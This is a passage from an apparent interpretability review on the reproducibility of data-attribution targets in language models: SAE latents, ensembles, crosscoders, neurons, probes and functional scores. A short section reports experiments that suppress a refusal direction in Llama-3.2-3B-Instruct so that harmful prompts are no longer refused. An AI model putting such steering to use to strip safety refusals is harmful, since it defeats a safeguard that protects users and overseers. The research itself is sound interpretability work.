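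The number of runs limits how precisely the chance of a match can be estimated. With five dictionaries, a latent in the anchor has four chances to reappear. If its true probability of reappearing is 0.8, it has a 41% chance of matching in all four and looking perfectly stable. With the 95 comparison runs that Gerasimov and colleagues used, the estimated probability for the same latent would have a standard error of about 0.04.

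### Controls

An agreement score is hard to interpret without knowing how high it could have been. The simplest check is to score the same run twice, keeping the model and dictionary fixed and changing only the sampling inside the attribution method. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) applies a similar check to measures of SAE quality, repeating them on a fixed SAE with new seeds. Based on this and two other checks, it concludes that two of the measures in a standard test suite should not be used to evaluate SAEs.

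If two scorings of the same run have a correlation of 0.7, and scorings of two different runs have a correlation of 0.35, the estimated correlation between the runs without sampling noise is 0.35 / 0.7 = 0.5. This correction assumes that the sampling noise is independent and equally large in both runs.

Estimating the curvature once per model and using it for all of that model's dictionaries saves compute, but the dictionaries then share the same sampling error in the curvature. In the variance model, this shared error inflates $\sigma_\alpha^2$ and looks like a difference between models. Estimating the curvature twice for at least one model would show how large this effect is.

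A second control shuffles the matches, pairing each latent with some other latent's counterpart. Some documents may have large gradients and score highly for almost any target, so two unrelated latents can share more of their top documents than $J_0$ predicts. If matched latents have a Jaccard index of 0.30 and shuffled ones have 0.25, most of the overlap is not specific to the feature. Shuffling only among latents that activate about equally often makes the test stricter.

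Chen and colleagues ran a comparable check on attention heads. They took the 100,000 training samples with the highest scores for one induction head in Pythia-14M and computed those samples' scores for every other head. The scores were highest for induction heads and about ten times lower for most other heads. The samples' influence is therefore selective, but not limited to the head used to choose them.

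The third control repeats the analysis on language models with random weights. These models have learned nothing, but their gradients still depend on which tokens a document contains. A document that shares many tokens with the probe text could score highly in every random model, so the resulting lists could agree quite well. An analyst should attribute only agreement above this level to training.

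Comparisons between dictionaries also need a baseline. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares every stability score with the score for random dictionaries. In some experiments with limited compute, the reconstruction loss appeared to have converged while the similarity between decoders was still within 1.5% of the random baseline. So good reconstruction is not evidence that two SAEs have learned the same latents.

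A reproducible latent does not necessarily affect the model's behaviour. In *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, Fujisawa and Kondo compared Qwen3-4B with a version fine-tuned on mathematics. They used crosscoders to find latents specific to one version, and these latents passed a test of reproducibility across seeds. But in 100 paired ablations, removing them had no detectable task-specific effect compared with a random control of the same magnitude. As a further control, they trained 12 crosscoders on two identical sets of activations, and none produced a latent that seemed specific to one version.

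### The seed check in Mechanistic Data Attribution

Chen and colleagues found that the top-ranked training samples were highly consistent across seeds, but they don't say which random choices they changed.

Even after the language model is trained, the method has several random elements. The probe uses random token sequences, and the curvature estimate uses a subset of the training data and sampled gradients. Retraining the language model with new seeds would be a much harder test of agreement than repeating these steps with new seeds, which would only score the same run twice.

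The first reading is more likely. In their retraining experiments, Chen and colleagues followed Pythia's original seeds and data order, and they list one fixed target for each model size, such as head 3 in layer 3 of Pythia-14M. In a model trained with another seed, the strongest induction head could be elsewhere. Researchers could find it with the induction score, but Chen and colleagues list no heads for other seeds.

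If this is right, the check shows that sampling noise is small but does not test $\sigma_\alpha^2$. An attention head needs no dictionary, so the variance model has only two parts here. If those parts were equal, two scorings of one model could have a correlation close to 1 while the scores from two models had a correlation of 0.5.

The written description of the check doesn't give the list length or the chance level either. Two random lists the same length as the one for the Pythia-14M interventions would share about 10% of their samples, while two random top-100 lists would usually share none.

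Some indirect evidence suggests that changing the model seed would reduce agreement only to a limited extent. In Pythia-14M, the three strongest induction heads shared many influential samples with each other and fewer with three heads of other kinds. Induction heads in separately trained models might share influential samples in the same way. But heads in one model also have the same training history and depend on the same surrounding layers, so they probably agree more than heads in different models would.

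*PolyPythias* would allow a direct test. An analyst could find the strongest induction head in each of the ten models of one size, choose checkpoints at which these heads have similar induction scores, and rank the same documents for all of them. Chen and colleagues scored the samples from the training steps around the head's formation, but each seed has its own data order, so the same steps in another model contain mostly different samples. The analyst would have to fix one list of documents for all the models and record which ones each model had already been trained on, since training on a document changes its gradient.

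It isn't known whether even two scorings of the same SAE latent in the same model would produce the same list, because Chen and colleagues present only example passages for the LaTeX and line-break features.

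## Making dictionary-based targets more stable

The simplest way to make an attribution repeatable is to publish the latent's encoder direction along with the list of documents. Anyone with the same language model can then compute the same target and should get nearly the same list. But the direction still comes from a single dictionary run, and if most other runs would have produced a different one, the list depends on which run was used.

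A target would be more useful if a colleague could find it in a newly trained dictionary without knowing its old index, for example by checking which latent responds to a fixed set of LaTeX passages. Its scores should change little when somebody retrains the SAE. It must also depend on what the language model learned from its data. A direction chosen at random and then kept fixed is stable, but its list of influential documents explains nothing about what the model learned.

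The remedies that researchers have tested mostly concern dictionary runs on a single language model and leave new model seeds aside.

### Keeping only the latents that reappear

An analyst can estimate each latent's reappearance probability and attribute only the latents above some threshold. Gerasimov and colleagues use a 95% threshold for stable latents. They tested three language models, with three layers and three dictionary sizes for each, and the share of latents above it ranged from 32% in Pythia-160M (layer 7, 65,536 latents) to 68% in Gemma-2-2B (layer 18, 16,384 latents).

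Counting latents overstates the loss somewhat, because stable latents activate more often. In the main GPT-2 dictionary, 64 latents are active on each token. The reported activation frequencies imply that 50% to 60% of these are stable and only about 4% are unstable. The rest reappear in some runs but in fewer than 95% of them. An analyst who accepts a lower probability of reappearance would therefore recover much of the lost coverage.

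The filter mostly drops rare and specific latents. In GPT-2, the unstable ones include a latent for surnames starting with "Hart" and one for medical words containing "bro" or "bron". Paulo and Belrose also found that the latents that fired least often had no counterpart in any other run.

Some of the lost latents are easy to interpret. One SAE on Pythia-160M had a latent for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. Its automatic description scored 0.865 for predicting where the latent was active, compared with an average of 0.72. Its counterpart in the second SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.1 and an unrelated description. Someone studying how the model learned legal citations would lose this target if they switched to the second SAE.

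Estimating reappearance probabilities takes many dictionary runs, but the crowding measure of Lim and colleagues is not the only shortcut. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) compute an alignment score for each latent, the dot product of its encoder and decoder directions. The score is close to 1 for many latents and close to 0 for many others, and it correlates at 0.65 with the latent's highest cosine similarity with any latent in another SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise unstable latents from their decoder directions. It worked almost as well on a new run as on the run it was trained on, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of about 0.7. The classifier needs labels from many runs, but an analyst can then apply it to any new dictionary trained on the same activations.

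A feature that passes the filter can still have unstable scores, since a match at cosine 0.7 can reorder the documents. Requiring a higher cosine between the encoder directions as well would be safer for attribution. An analyst filtering across model seeds would have to count matches by correlated activations instead of cosines.

### Pooling latents from several runs

Gerasimov and colleagues also used several dictionary runs to build a new dictionary:

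1. Go through the latents of all the SAEs in order, and add a latent to the pool only if its cosine with every latent already there is below 0.7.
2. Estimate how often each latent in the pool reappears across the source SAEs.
3. Start a new SAE with the 16,384 most probable latents.
4. Train it briefly, on about 2 million tokens.

The new SAE reconstructed GPT-2's activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE with the same extra training. An SAE built from the least probable latents did worse than one trained from random weights on the same number of tokens. A modest number of source SAEs was enough for stable latents to dominate the new dictionary. On a standard test suite, the score for automatic descriptions rose from 0.818 to 0.850, and the score for detecting concepts with a single latent rose from 0.656 to 0.673. Results on two tests that involve removing latents were slightly worse.

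However, pooling can't add many highly stable latents. Nearly every ordinary SAE already contains the latents that appear in 95% of runs, so the remaining places in the pool go to less reliable ones. In the run that Gerasimov and colleagues show, the least probable of the selected latents reappeared only about 30% of the time. The brief training then lowered the probability of some latents further, which they interpret as a sign that less stable directions help with reconstruction. Because training can change the probabilities, an analyst would need to estimate them again afterward.

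Which latents remain after removing duplicates also depends on the order in which they are added to the pool. Suppose three latents lie in a plane at 0°, 40° and 80°. Neighbouring latents have a cosine of 0.77, and the outer two have a cosine of 0.17. If they are added in that order, the first and third remain. If the latent at 40° is added first, only that one remains. A good test for attribution would be to build two pools from separate sets of SAEs and compare the document rankings for their matched latents.

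Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, keep every latent instead. Their simpler method, naive bagging, trains SAEs from different initial weights and averages their reconstructions. This is equivalent to one large SAE that contains all their latents, with each activation divided by the number of SAEs. Their other method, boosting, trains each SAE on the errors left by the ones before it and adds up the reconstructions. They compared ensembles of eight SAEs with a single SAE that had the same total number of latents:

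| Language model | Stability, single SAE | Stability, bagging | Stability, boosting | Explained variance, single SAE | Explained variance, bagging | Explained variance, boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU-1L | 0.372 | 0.745 | 0.707 | 0.946 | 0.895 | 0.961 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.204 | 0.731 | 0.680 | 0.987 | 0.929 | 0.998 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.268 | 0.633 | 0.583 | 0.948 | 0.974 | 0.995 |

Stability here is a latent's highest cosine similarity with any latent in four other runs, averaged over all latents. This measure favours ensembles. If a latent has a 20% chance of a match in any one SAE, it has a 59% chance of at least one match across four single SAEs, but a 99.9% chance across four ensembles of eight, which contain 32 SAEs in total. Ensembling improves coverage by making a given feature more likely to be present somewhere, but it doesn't make the latent itself more reproducible.

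An ensemble can produce a steadier target if the analyst averages the counterparts of a latent. Take $J$ encoder directions of length 1 from different runs, with a cosine of $c$ between any two of them. Their average has a squared length of $(1 + (J-1)c)/J$, and its dot product with an average from $J$ other runs is $c$. The cosine between the two averages is therefore

$$c_J = \frac{J c}{1 + (J-1)\,c}.$$

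At $c = 0.7$, averaging over four runs raises the cosine to 0.90, and averaging over eight raises it to 0.95. Averaging requires a latent to have a counterpart in each run, so it makes reproducible latents more stable but doesn't help those that rarely reappear.

Without this averaging, duplicate latents in a bagged ensemble cause problems. Gadgil and colleagues tried to remove gender information from a profession classifier by deleting the 20 latents most related to gender. For professors and nurses, bagging scored lowest, at 0.021, compared with 0.047 for the single large SAE and 0.066 for boosting. They suspect that similar latents remained after the deletion. Similarly, eight copies of a LaTeX latent would produce eight overlapping lists of documents, which an analyst shouldn't count as separate findings.

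Boosting produces fewer duplicates, and its later SAEs learn narrower features. On Pythia-160M, for example, one of these features is for programming text with terms like "syntax error" and "Java". But each SAE trains on what the earlier ones missed, so changing the first SAE's seed changes the training data for all the others. With any of these methods, pooling latents from separately trained language models requires first aligning the models' activation spaces.

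### Changing how the dictionary trains

Changing the training objective can make even a single SAE more reproducible. The L1 penalty, the oldest example, does this but worsens reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues also tried giving more weight to reconstruction errors in directions where the activations vary little. This also reduced the number of unstable latents, but again made reconstruction much worse.

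Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, restrict the decoder directions instead. Each direction must be a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. Because there are hundreds of millions of activations, they average over 32,000 cluster centres instead. A relaxed version lets each direction deviate slightly from the average. They measure stability as the average cosine between two dictionaries after one-to-one matching. On DINOv2, the relaxed version scored 0.927 and TopK scored 0.542, with almost the same explained variance (89.3% and 89.5%).

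This is the largest improvement reported for any of these methods, but there are reasons to doubt it. The published code starts each latent at a cluster centre rather than at a random direction, so two runs with the same centres begin with the same dictionary. Brzozowski and Chung, citing their own concurrent work, argue that the stability comes from this shared starting point. Recomputing the centres with a new seed for each run would be a fairer test. Fel and colleagues also worked only with image models, and when Gerasimov and colleagues tried the method on text, they couldn't get competitive reconstruction.

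Another approach gives the latents a fixed order. A Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct the activation from only its first few latents, then from a larger group, and so on. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, extend this from a handful of groups to every cut-off, so that the most useful latents come first. They use the same stability measure as Fel and colleagues. On artificial data, their SAE's stability between seeds was 0.664, compared with 0.572 for an ordinary TopK SAE. On Gemma-2-2B, its average stability was lower than that of Matryoshka SAEs, although its earliest latents were more stable.

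The order of the latents is only partly reproducible, so latent 950 can represent different features in different runs, and comparing runs still requires a matching rule. On Gemma-2-2B, the rank correlation between the orders of two runs reached almost 0.8. With 4,096 latents, a correlation of 0.8 means that a latent typically moves by about 750 places, so its index can at most narrow the search for its counterpart.

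Brzozowski and Chung's own method forces the alignment score of every latent to equal 1. For a decoder direction $d$ and a freely trainable vector $g$, the encoder direction is

$$w = g + \frac{1 - g \cdot d}{\|d\|^2}\, d,$$

which always satisfies $w \cdot d = 1$. They compare runs by each latent's highest decoder cosine, averaged over the dictionary. For TopK SAEs with 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B, this average was higher with the constraint than without it throughout training. In their tests the constraint generally improved reconstruction too, so it seems to avoid the usual trade-off. It doesn't make the two directions parallel, however. If $d$ has length 1 and $w$ has length 2, the cosine between them is only 0.5, and a stable decoder could still come with an unstable encoder.

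The choice of training text also affects stability. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) trains the dictionary on text generated by the language model itself, on the theory that external text contains material the model handles poorly. In Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, SAEs trained this way shared a larger proportion of their latents across seeds than SAEs trained on mixed or instruction data. Text from a different Pythia model gave lower overlap than the model's own. With generated text, however, tracing a latent to the SAE training examples that shaped it would lead to the model's own samples rather than to collected documents. Generated text also complicates the refitting question, because removing a pretraining document would change the generated text too.

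All these methods change the SAE but not the language model. To use them across model seeds, researchers would have to apply the same constraint to a dictionary that covers several models.

### Why a reproducible dictionary can be wrong

Agreement between runs rules out some errors, but not a mistake that every run makes. Suppose two features have directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$, and each activation is the sum of independent random multiples of them, both with mean zero and equal variance. Given enough data, principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions of greatest variance, will always return the direction halfway between the two features and the direction perpendicular to it. Neither is one of the features, so an attribution to the first component would reliably list documents for a mixture of both.

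Wang and colleagues' results on artificial data show the same problem in SAEs. Ordinary SAEs had an average cosine similarity of 0.572 with each other but only 0.479 with the true features, so the runs shared some of their errors. Ordered SAEs averaged 0.664 with each other and 0.814 with the true features, as we would expect if each run came close to the true features but made different errors.

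A dictionary can also be stable because it has learned very little. Wang and colleagues trained ordered SAEs on two different text collections, starting from the same initial weights. Stability over the whole dictionary was about 0.8, much higher than with different initial weights. They suspect that the later latents had barely moved from their starting values. Such latents would score very well as targets on any measure of agreement, even though they reflect the random initial weights more than the text.

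Tests against known answers can help tell these cases apart. Fel and colleagues made collages of known objects, ran them through image models, and checked whether each object got its own latent. Their relaxed archetypal SAEs reached about 0.95 accuracy, compared with 0.82 for TopK. This is good evidence that the constraint does more than repeat a starting point, at least on simple images. Nobody has a list of the true features for real language models, so researchers must rely on partial checks, such as whether removing a latent has the effect expected from its description.

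### Attributing to a subspace

Unstable latents in GPT-2 span much the same subspace in every run, even though the individual directions change. An analyst could therefore use the whole subspace as the target. Let the columns of $U$ be perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span it, so that $P = UU^\top$ projects an activation onto the subspace. For the activation $x(\theta)$ at one test token, define the target as half the squared length of the projection:

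$$f(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|P\,x(\theta)\|^2.$$

Because $P$ is symmetric and projecting twice is the same as projecting once, the gradient is $J^\top P x$, where $J$ is again the matrix of derivatives of $x$ with respect to $\theta$. Putting this into the influence formula gives

$$I(z) = (P x) \cdot v(z), \qquad v(z) = -J H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(z).$$

The score for a single latent was $w \cdot v(z)$. Here the activation's projection onto the subspace replaces $w$, so the score doesn't depend on which directions the SAE learned within that subspace. Rotating those directions within the subspace changes $U$ to $UR$ but leaves $P$ the same, because $URR^\top U^\top = UU^\top = P$.

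Documents A and B from the earlier example shift the activations by $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and they swapped places between two dictionary runs. If the test activation is $(2, 1)$ and the target is the whole plane, A scores 2 and B scores 1. These scores are the same in every run that recovers the plane, whatever directions the run uses.

In practice, each run recovers a subspace only approximately. If the largest angle between the subspaces from two runs is $\gamma$, a document's scores can differ by at most $\|x\|\,\|v(z)\| \sin\gamma$. This bound depends on the length of the whole activation, so a small angle can matter if most of the activation lies outside the subspace. For example, if the projection is a tenth as long as the activation, a 10° angle could change a score by more than its largest possible original value.

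The result also depends on the zero point. If the analyst first subtracts $(1.5, 0)$ from the test activation, the remainder is $(0.5, 1)$ and B ranks above A. The SAE's decoder bias would be a poor zero point because it can change with each dictionary run, whereas the language model's mean activation on a fixed set of texts stays the same.

With these choices fixed, the target changes smoothly as the model changes, unlike a TopK latent, because no latent enters or leaves the top $K$. Rotating the dictionary within the subspace also leaves the target unchanged, so the flat directions that made the refitting term so large for a single latent no longer contribute.

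Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, give a reason to expect that some concepts need a target like this. They argue that many concepts lie on curved shapes with a few dimensions rather than along single directions. Suppose a model arranges the days of the week around a circle. An SAE, they say, can capture the circle with a small group of latents that together span its plane, or with latents that each cover one stretch of it. In the second case, another run could divide the circle at different points, and no latent would have an exact counterpart. Bhalla and colleagues recommend looking for coherent groups of latents. This would also be a sensible way to choose the subspace.

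However, the squared length ignores direction within the subspace. If the circle is centred on the zero point, every day gives the same value, so the target measures how strongly the model represents some day of the week, but not which one. A document that shifts the activation $(2, 1)$ by $(-1, 2)$ moves it towards a different day but scores zero, because the shift is perpendicular to the activation.

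A subspace may also contain several unrelated concepts, and then no single label describes the list of documents. This problem gets worse as the subspace grows. A random subspace as large as the one GPT-2's unstable latents span would capture about 60% of an activation's squared length on average, so such a target measures little more than the activation's overall size. A plane or another small subspace would be far more specific, but there is less evidence that small groups of unstable latents span the same subspace in every run.

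It may be possible to recover separate features from a shared subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues tried this in their artificial example. They took activations on which exactly one unstable latent was active, added the reconstruction error to that latent's contribution, and clustered the results. The cluster centres were much closer to the true features than the SAE's own latents. But the method required the number of features in advance, and putting the recovered directions back into the SAE and retraining its encoder did not improve reconstruction.

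### Dictionaries trained on several models at once

A subspace in one language model has no fixed counterpart in a model trained with another seed, and the same is true of a filtered or pooled latent. One way to supply the counterpart is to train a single dictionary on several models. A crosscoder can do this if all the models read the same tokens. With $x^{(s)}$ as the activation of model $s$, it computes

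$$a = \sigma\Big(\sum_s W_{\text{enc}}^{(s)} x^{(s)} + b\Big), \qquad \hat{x}^{(s)} = W_{\text{dec}}^{(s)} a + b^{(s)}.$$

Because the models share the activations $a$, latent 950 is the same unit in all of them, so an analyst can compute its influence scores in each model and compare the rankings. For a subspace target, the analyst would choose one group of latents for all the models and use the subspace that their decoder directions span in each model.

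The shared encoder causes a problem for attribution. If model 1's activations are enough to detect LaTeX, the reconstruction loss doesn't force the crosscoder to read LaTeX from model 2 as well. The latent's encoder direction in model 2 could be close to zero, and every document would then score close to zero there, even if model 2 represents LaTeX well. To avoid this, the analyst could fit a separate encoder for each model after training the crosscoder, to predict the shared activation from that model's activations alone.

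A joint dictionary also has its own random seed, so another joint run could learn different latents, and the analyst would still need to filter or pool them. A latent shared by the training models also might not exist in the next model. Researchers could test this with the *PolyPythias* models by training a joint dictionary on nine of the ten models of one size, fitting an encoder for the tenth, and checking on new text how well the encoder predicts each latent's activation. Repeating this with each model left out in turn would estimate the probability that a latent reappears under a new model seed. Some latents, such as one for words containing "cran", might be predictable from the tokens alone, so the test needs a control with random weights.

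## Targets defined without a learned dictionary

Even a dictionary trained on several models at once depends on its own random seed. An analyst can avoid this source of variation by choosing a target that needs no dictionary, such as a neuron, a direction fitted to labelled text, or a model's score on a test. This removes the dictionary part $\beta_{md}(z)$ from the variance model, but some of these targets introduce another source of variation.

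### Neurons

Neurons are part of a model's architecture, so two analysts studying the same model will always find the same neuron 512 in a given layer. The usual objection to using neurons is that many respond to several unrelated kinds of text. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the field gave up on neurons too early. They looked for the neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B choose the right verb form, such as "are" rather than "is" after "The parents", and compared them with SAE latents from the same model.

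To test a set of neurons, they replaced the activations of all other neurons with average values and measured how strongly the model still preferred the correct verb. If $m$ is the size of this preference,

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{only the set intact}) - m(\text{everything replaced})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{everything replaced})}.$$

With preferences of 3.6, 0 and 4, for example, the faithfulness is 0.9. The reverse test replaced only the set, which should destroy the preference. About 200 neurons did almost perfectly on both tests, and the SAEs needed about the same number of units. Earlier comparisons favoured SAEs partly because they used the outputs of the feed-forward layers, which mix the neurons together. Sets chosen from those outputs had to be about 100 times larger.

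A single neuron can also affect a model's answer. Arora and colleagues asked the model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and scaled the activation of one neuron in layer 23. In most cases, this changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

Chen and colleagues give a recipe for attributing training data to a neuron but report no results for one. The recipe at least avoids the zero scores that the same formula gives for SAE latents, because a neuron's weights do affect the next-token loss. Take a neuron with activation $a = \sigma(w \cdot x)$, a training token with input $x$ and a test token with input $x'$. If the curvature is the same in every direction, the score is

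$$I = -\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\,\sigma'(w \cdot x)\,\sigma'(w \cdot x')\,(x \cdot x').$$

A training token scores highly if its input resembles the test token's and a higher activation would have lowered the document's loss. The recipe also includes the neuron's output weights, but they contribute nothing here because the activation doesn't depend on them.

When a model is retrained with a different seed, neuron 512 in the new model is unrelated to neuron 512 in the original, which may have no close counterpart at any index. By the standard that Gurnee and colleagues used, only 1.3% of the neurons in GPT-2 medium were universal. Even if the document rankings for those neurons agreed perfectly, about 99% of attributions to randomly chosen neurons would have no matching neuron for comparison. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024)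 suggests that neurons with several meanings may hide features that the models share. For instance, two models could both represent LaTeX but divide it among different neurons.

The number of counterparts also depends on the checkpoint. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* reports that universal neurons appear early in training and then grow steadily in number, especially in the deeper layers. A neuron traced at an early checkpoint may therefore lack a counterpart it would have later.

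In models with gated feed-forward layers, such as Llama, the sign of a neuron's activation is also arbitrary. The activation is a product, $a = g(w_g \cdot x)\,(w_u \cdot x)$, where $g$ is a fixed nonlinear function. Reversing the signs of $w_u$ and the neuron's output weights reverses the sign of $a$ but leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Two models trained from different seeds could therefore learn the same neuron with opposite signs, and documents scored as supporting it in one model would be scored as opposing it in the other. An analyst can fix this by matching neurons on the absolute value of their correlation and reversing the sign of the scores where the correlation is negative.

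Arora and colleagues didn't compare models trained from different seeds, but their method suggests a way to avoid matching features between them. One could search each model for the neurons behind a given behaviour and use those neurons as a group. For the Dallas question, they traced 257 neurons, picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted these into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. The groups matched those that other researchers had found in a different model using transcoders. This is limited evidence that the groups recur, because people who already knew the earlier groups picked the neurons by hand, which made a match quite likely. Changing the activations of the "state" group didn't change the model's top answer.

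### Directions fitted to labelled examples

Concept Influence can use a linear probe as its target, and the simplest probe is the difference between two averages. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, computed one for refusal in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. If $\mu_{\text{harmful}}$ and $\mu_{\text{harmless}}$ are the model's average activations on the two kinds of prompt, the direction is

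$$r = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\|\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}\|}.$$

An analyst would then use $r$ in place of the latent's direction $w$ in the score $w \cdot v(z)$.

The same labels define the concept in both models, so the analyst can run the same labelled prompts through each and compute a direction there, without having to match features between them. The calculation uses no random seed. In a rotated copy of the first model, $r$ would rotate along with the activations, so the scores would stay the same.

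The choice of labelled examples does vary, however, and it takes the place of the dictionary run. Suppose the true averages are a distance $\delta$ apart, each class has standard deviation $s$ in each of $m$ dimensions, and the analyst has $n$ examples per class. Two directions computed from separate samples then have a cosine of about

$$\frac{\delta^2}{\delta^2 + 2ms^2/n}.$$

Habibi and colleagues used 484 examples per class, and the two classes were about 2.4 standard deviations apart. With these values, the cosine is 0.93 if the variation is spread over 100 dimensions, but only 0.31 if it is spread evenly over all 3,072 dimensions of the model's activations. The first case is probably closer to the truth, since activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Even in the second case, ten times as many labels would raise the cosine to 0.82, and collecting labels usually takes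 far fewer resources than dictionary runs.

Using the same labelled examples in every model would hide this variation. If all the LaTeX examples came from physics papers, every model would yield a direction for a mixture of LaTeX and physics. The document rankings would agree well but share the same error. To measure the variation, the analyst should draw several labelled samples and compute a direction from each one in every model.

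A probe can also find something that the model represents but hardly uses. Habibi and colleagues tested this by intervening on the refusal direction in several layers, using 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts:

| Layer | Separation of the classes, in standard deviations | Harmful prompts still refused after suppressing the direction | Harmless prompts refused after adding the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
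| 7 | 2.49 | 9 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| 8 | 2.45 | 1 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| 9 | 2.42 | 0 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| 10 | 2.39 | 0 of 16 | 15 of 16 |

Layer 7 separated the two classes best, but suppressing its direction left more than half of the refusals in place. Suppressing the layer 8 direction stopped nearly all refusals, but adding it caused none. Someone who chose the layer by separation alone would attribute documents to a direction with limited control over refusal. To suppress a direction, Habibi and colleagues subtracted 2.1 times the activation's component along it, which reverses the component instead of just removing it.

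Some probes may work without relying on anything the model learned in training. For example, a probe for LaTeX could probably work on a model with random weights, because backslashes and dollar signs are visible in the tokens themselves. An analyst should fit the same probe to such a model before attributing the direction to the training documents.

### Functional scores

An analyst can also attribute to a function instead of to the unit that performs it. For induction, this would mean applying the copying test to every head and adding up the results,

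$$F(\theta) = \sum_h f_h(\theta),$$

where $f_h$ measures how strongly head $h$ pushes the model towards the token it should copy. No head needs a counterpart in the next model, and if one head takes over another's role, the sum hardly changes.

Chen and colleagues traced one head at a time, but several of their results favour the sum. In Pythia-14M, the influential samples for one induction head overlapped with those for the others and affected them too. The artificial text generated from that model's top samples, which drew on around 900 patterns, also worked in larger models:

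| Model trained | Model that supplied the patterns | Induction score without the text | Score with the text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 14M | 0.432 | 0.485 | +12.3% |
| 31M | 14M | 0.472 | 0.523 | +10.8% |
| 70M | 14M | 0.304 | 0.352 | +15.8% |
| 160M | 14M | 0.508 | 0.558 | +9.8% |
| 160M | 160M | 0.508 | 0.521 | +2.6% |

The patterns came from tracing head 3 in layer 3 of the smallest model, yet they helped head 10 in layer 5 of the largest. That would be surprising if the influential samples were specific to one head. The larger models also received less artificial text (10,000 samples for the 160M model, compared to 100,000 for the 14M model).

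Patterns from the 14M model worked better in the 160M model than the 160M model's own patterns. Chen and colleagues see this as strong evidence that the same kinds of data drive induction at every size. But the comparison appears to rest on one training run for each set of patterns, so chance could explain the difference. The table also compares each model only with one trained ordinarily, not with one trained on other artificial text. Since the scores come from the end of a fixed window, a higher score may only mean the head formed sooner.

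The heads' roles were less stable in the larger model. In Pythia-14M, the interventions changed no head's induction score by more than about 0.1, the changes mostly went in the same direction, and the induction heads kept their role. In Pythia-160M, the head that lost 0.26 stopped doing induction while others grew stronger. Chen and colleagues describe these observations as preliminary and suggest that larger models can redistribute a role among redundant heads. If so, a document could score as harmful to one head without weakening the model's induction overall.

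Adding up separate MDA scores for each head wouldn't capture this kind of compensation, because each score treats the other heads as fixed. Suppose two heads have one weight each, and the curvature matrix is

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The 1s mean that strengthening one head reduces the benefit of strengthening the other. If a document's gradient pushes the first head up by 1 and does not push the second, scoring the heads separately gives $1/2$ and 0, which sum to $1/2$. Inverting the whole matrix gives changes of $2/3$ and $-1/3$, which sum to $1/3$. A functional score therefore needs a curvature estimate that covers all the heads together, which takes more compute than estimating curvature in MDA's small subspaces.

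An even broader target is in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text, which can be measured without reference to the heads. Chen and colleagues measured it as the loss at token 500 of a passage minus the average loss over the first 50 tokens. A more negative score means the model makes better use of the earlier text. The score became more negative when interventions strengthened the induction heads and less negative when they weakened them. Anyone can compute this score for any model without searching for a component. But many other abilities also help with long passages, so a document could improve in-context learning without affecting induction.

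*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compares four small models trained in the same setting from different seeds. It uses susceptibilities, which estimate how each attention head responds when the training data shift slightly towards a particular token in its context. On its maps, tokens with similar effects on the heads appear close together. Reordering the heads doesn't change the distances between tokens, so the maps can be compared without matching heads between models. The four maps had very similar overall shapes, including a separate fin made up of spacing tokens. However, the researchers studied three of the seeds less closely and couldn't explain the remaining differences.

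Induction is an unusually favourable case, so results for it are weak evidence about features in general. It lowers the loss on almost any text, and so much of the corpus supports it that the heads still began to form when Chen and colleagues masked 95% of the samples. Different heads and models are therefore likely to benefit from the same data. Random repeated sequences also provide unlimited test cases with known answers. A latent for legal citations may depend on far fewer documents, and nobody has an equally precise test for it.

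Models can also pass the same test in different ways. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* describes attention heads for several language tasks that emerge after similar amounts of training in models of different sizes. But it cites a study in which two models with different initial weights learned qualitatively different circuits for modular addition (adding numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock). Both models could get the same score on addition while different documents helped form each circuit.

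### Learned behavioural policies

Many behaviours, such as refusing harmful requests, have no known circuit to trace. Habibi and colleagues therefore developed Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution (SMDA), which fits a simple model of the behaviour and attributes changes in that model to training examples.

For each of $n$ prompts, they record the activations of 75 SAE latents, which form the rows of a matrix $X$, and the log-probability that the language model's response starts with "I can't", which goes into a list $Y$. The policy is a list of weights $W$, one for each latent, that predicts $Y$ from $X$. They fit it by ridge regression, which penalises large weights:

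$$U W = X^\top Y, \qquad U = X^\top X + \lambda \mathbf{I}.$$

Next, they take one gradient step on a training example and measure the changes in the model's activations and log-probabilities, $\Delta X$ and $\Delta Y$. Differentiating both sides of the equation gives $\Delta U\, W + U\, \Delta W = \Delta X^\top Y + X^\top \Delta Y$, and therefore

$$\Delta W = U^{-1}\big(\Delta X^\top Y + X^\top \Delta Y - \Delta U\, W\big), \qquad \Delta U = \Delta X^\top X + X^\top \Delta X.$$

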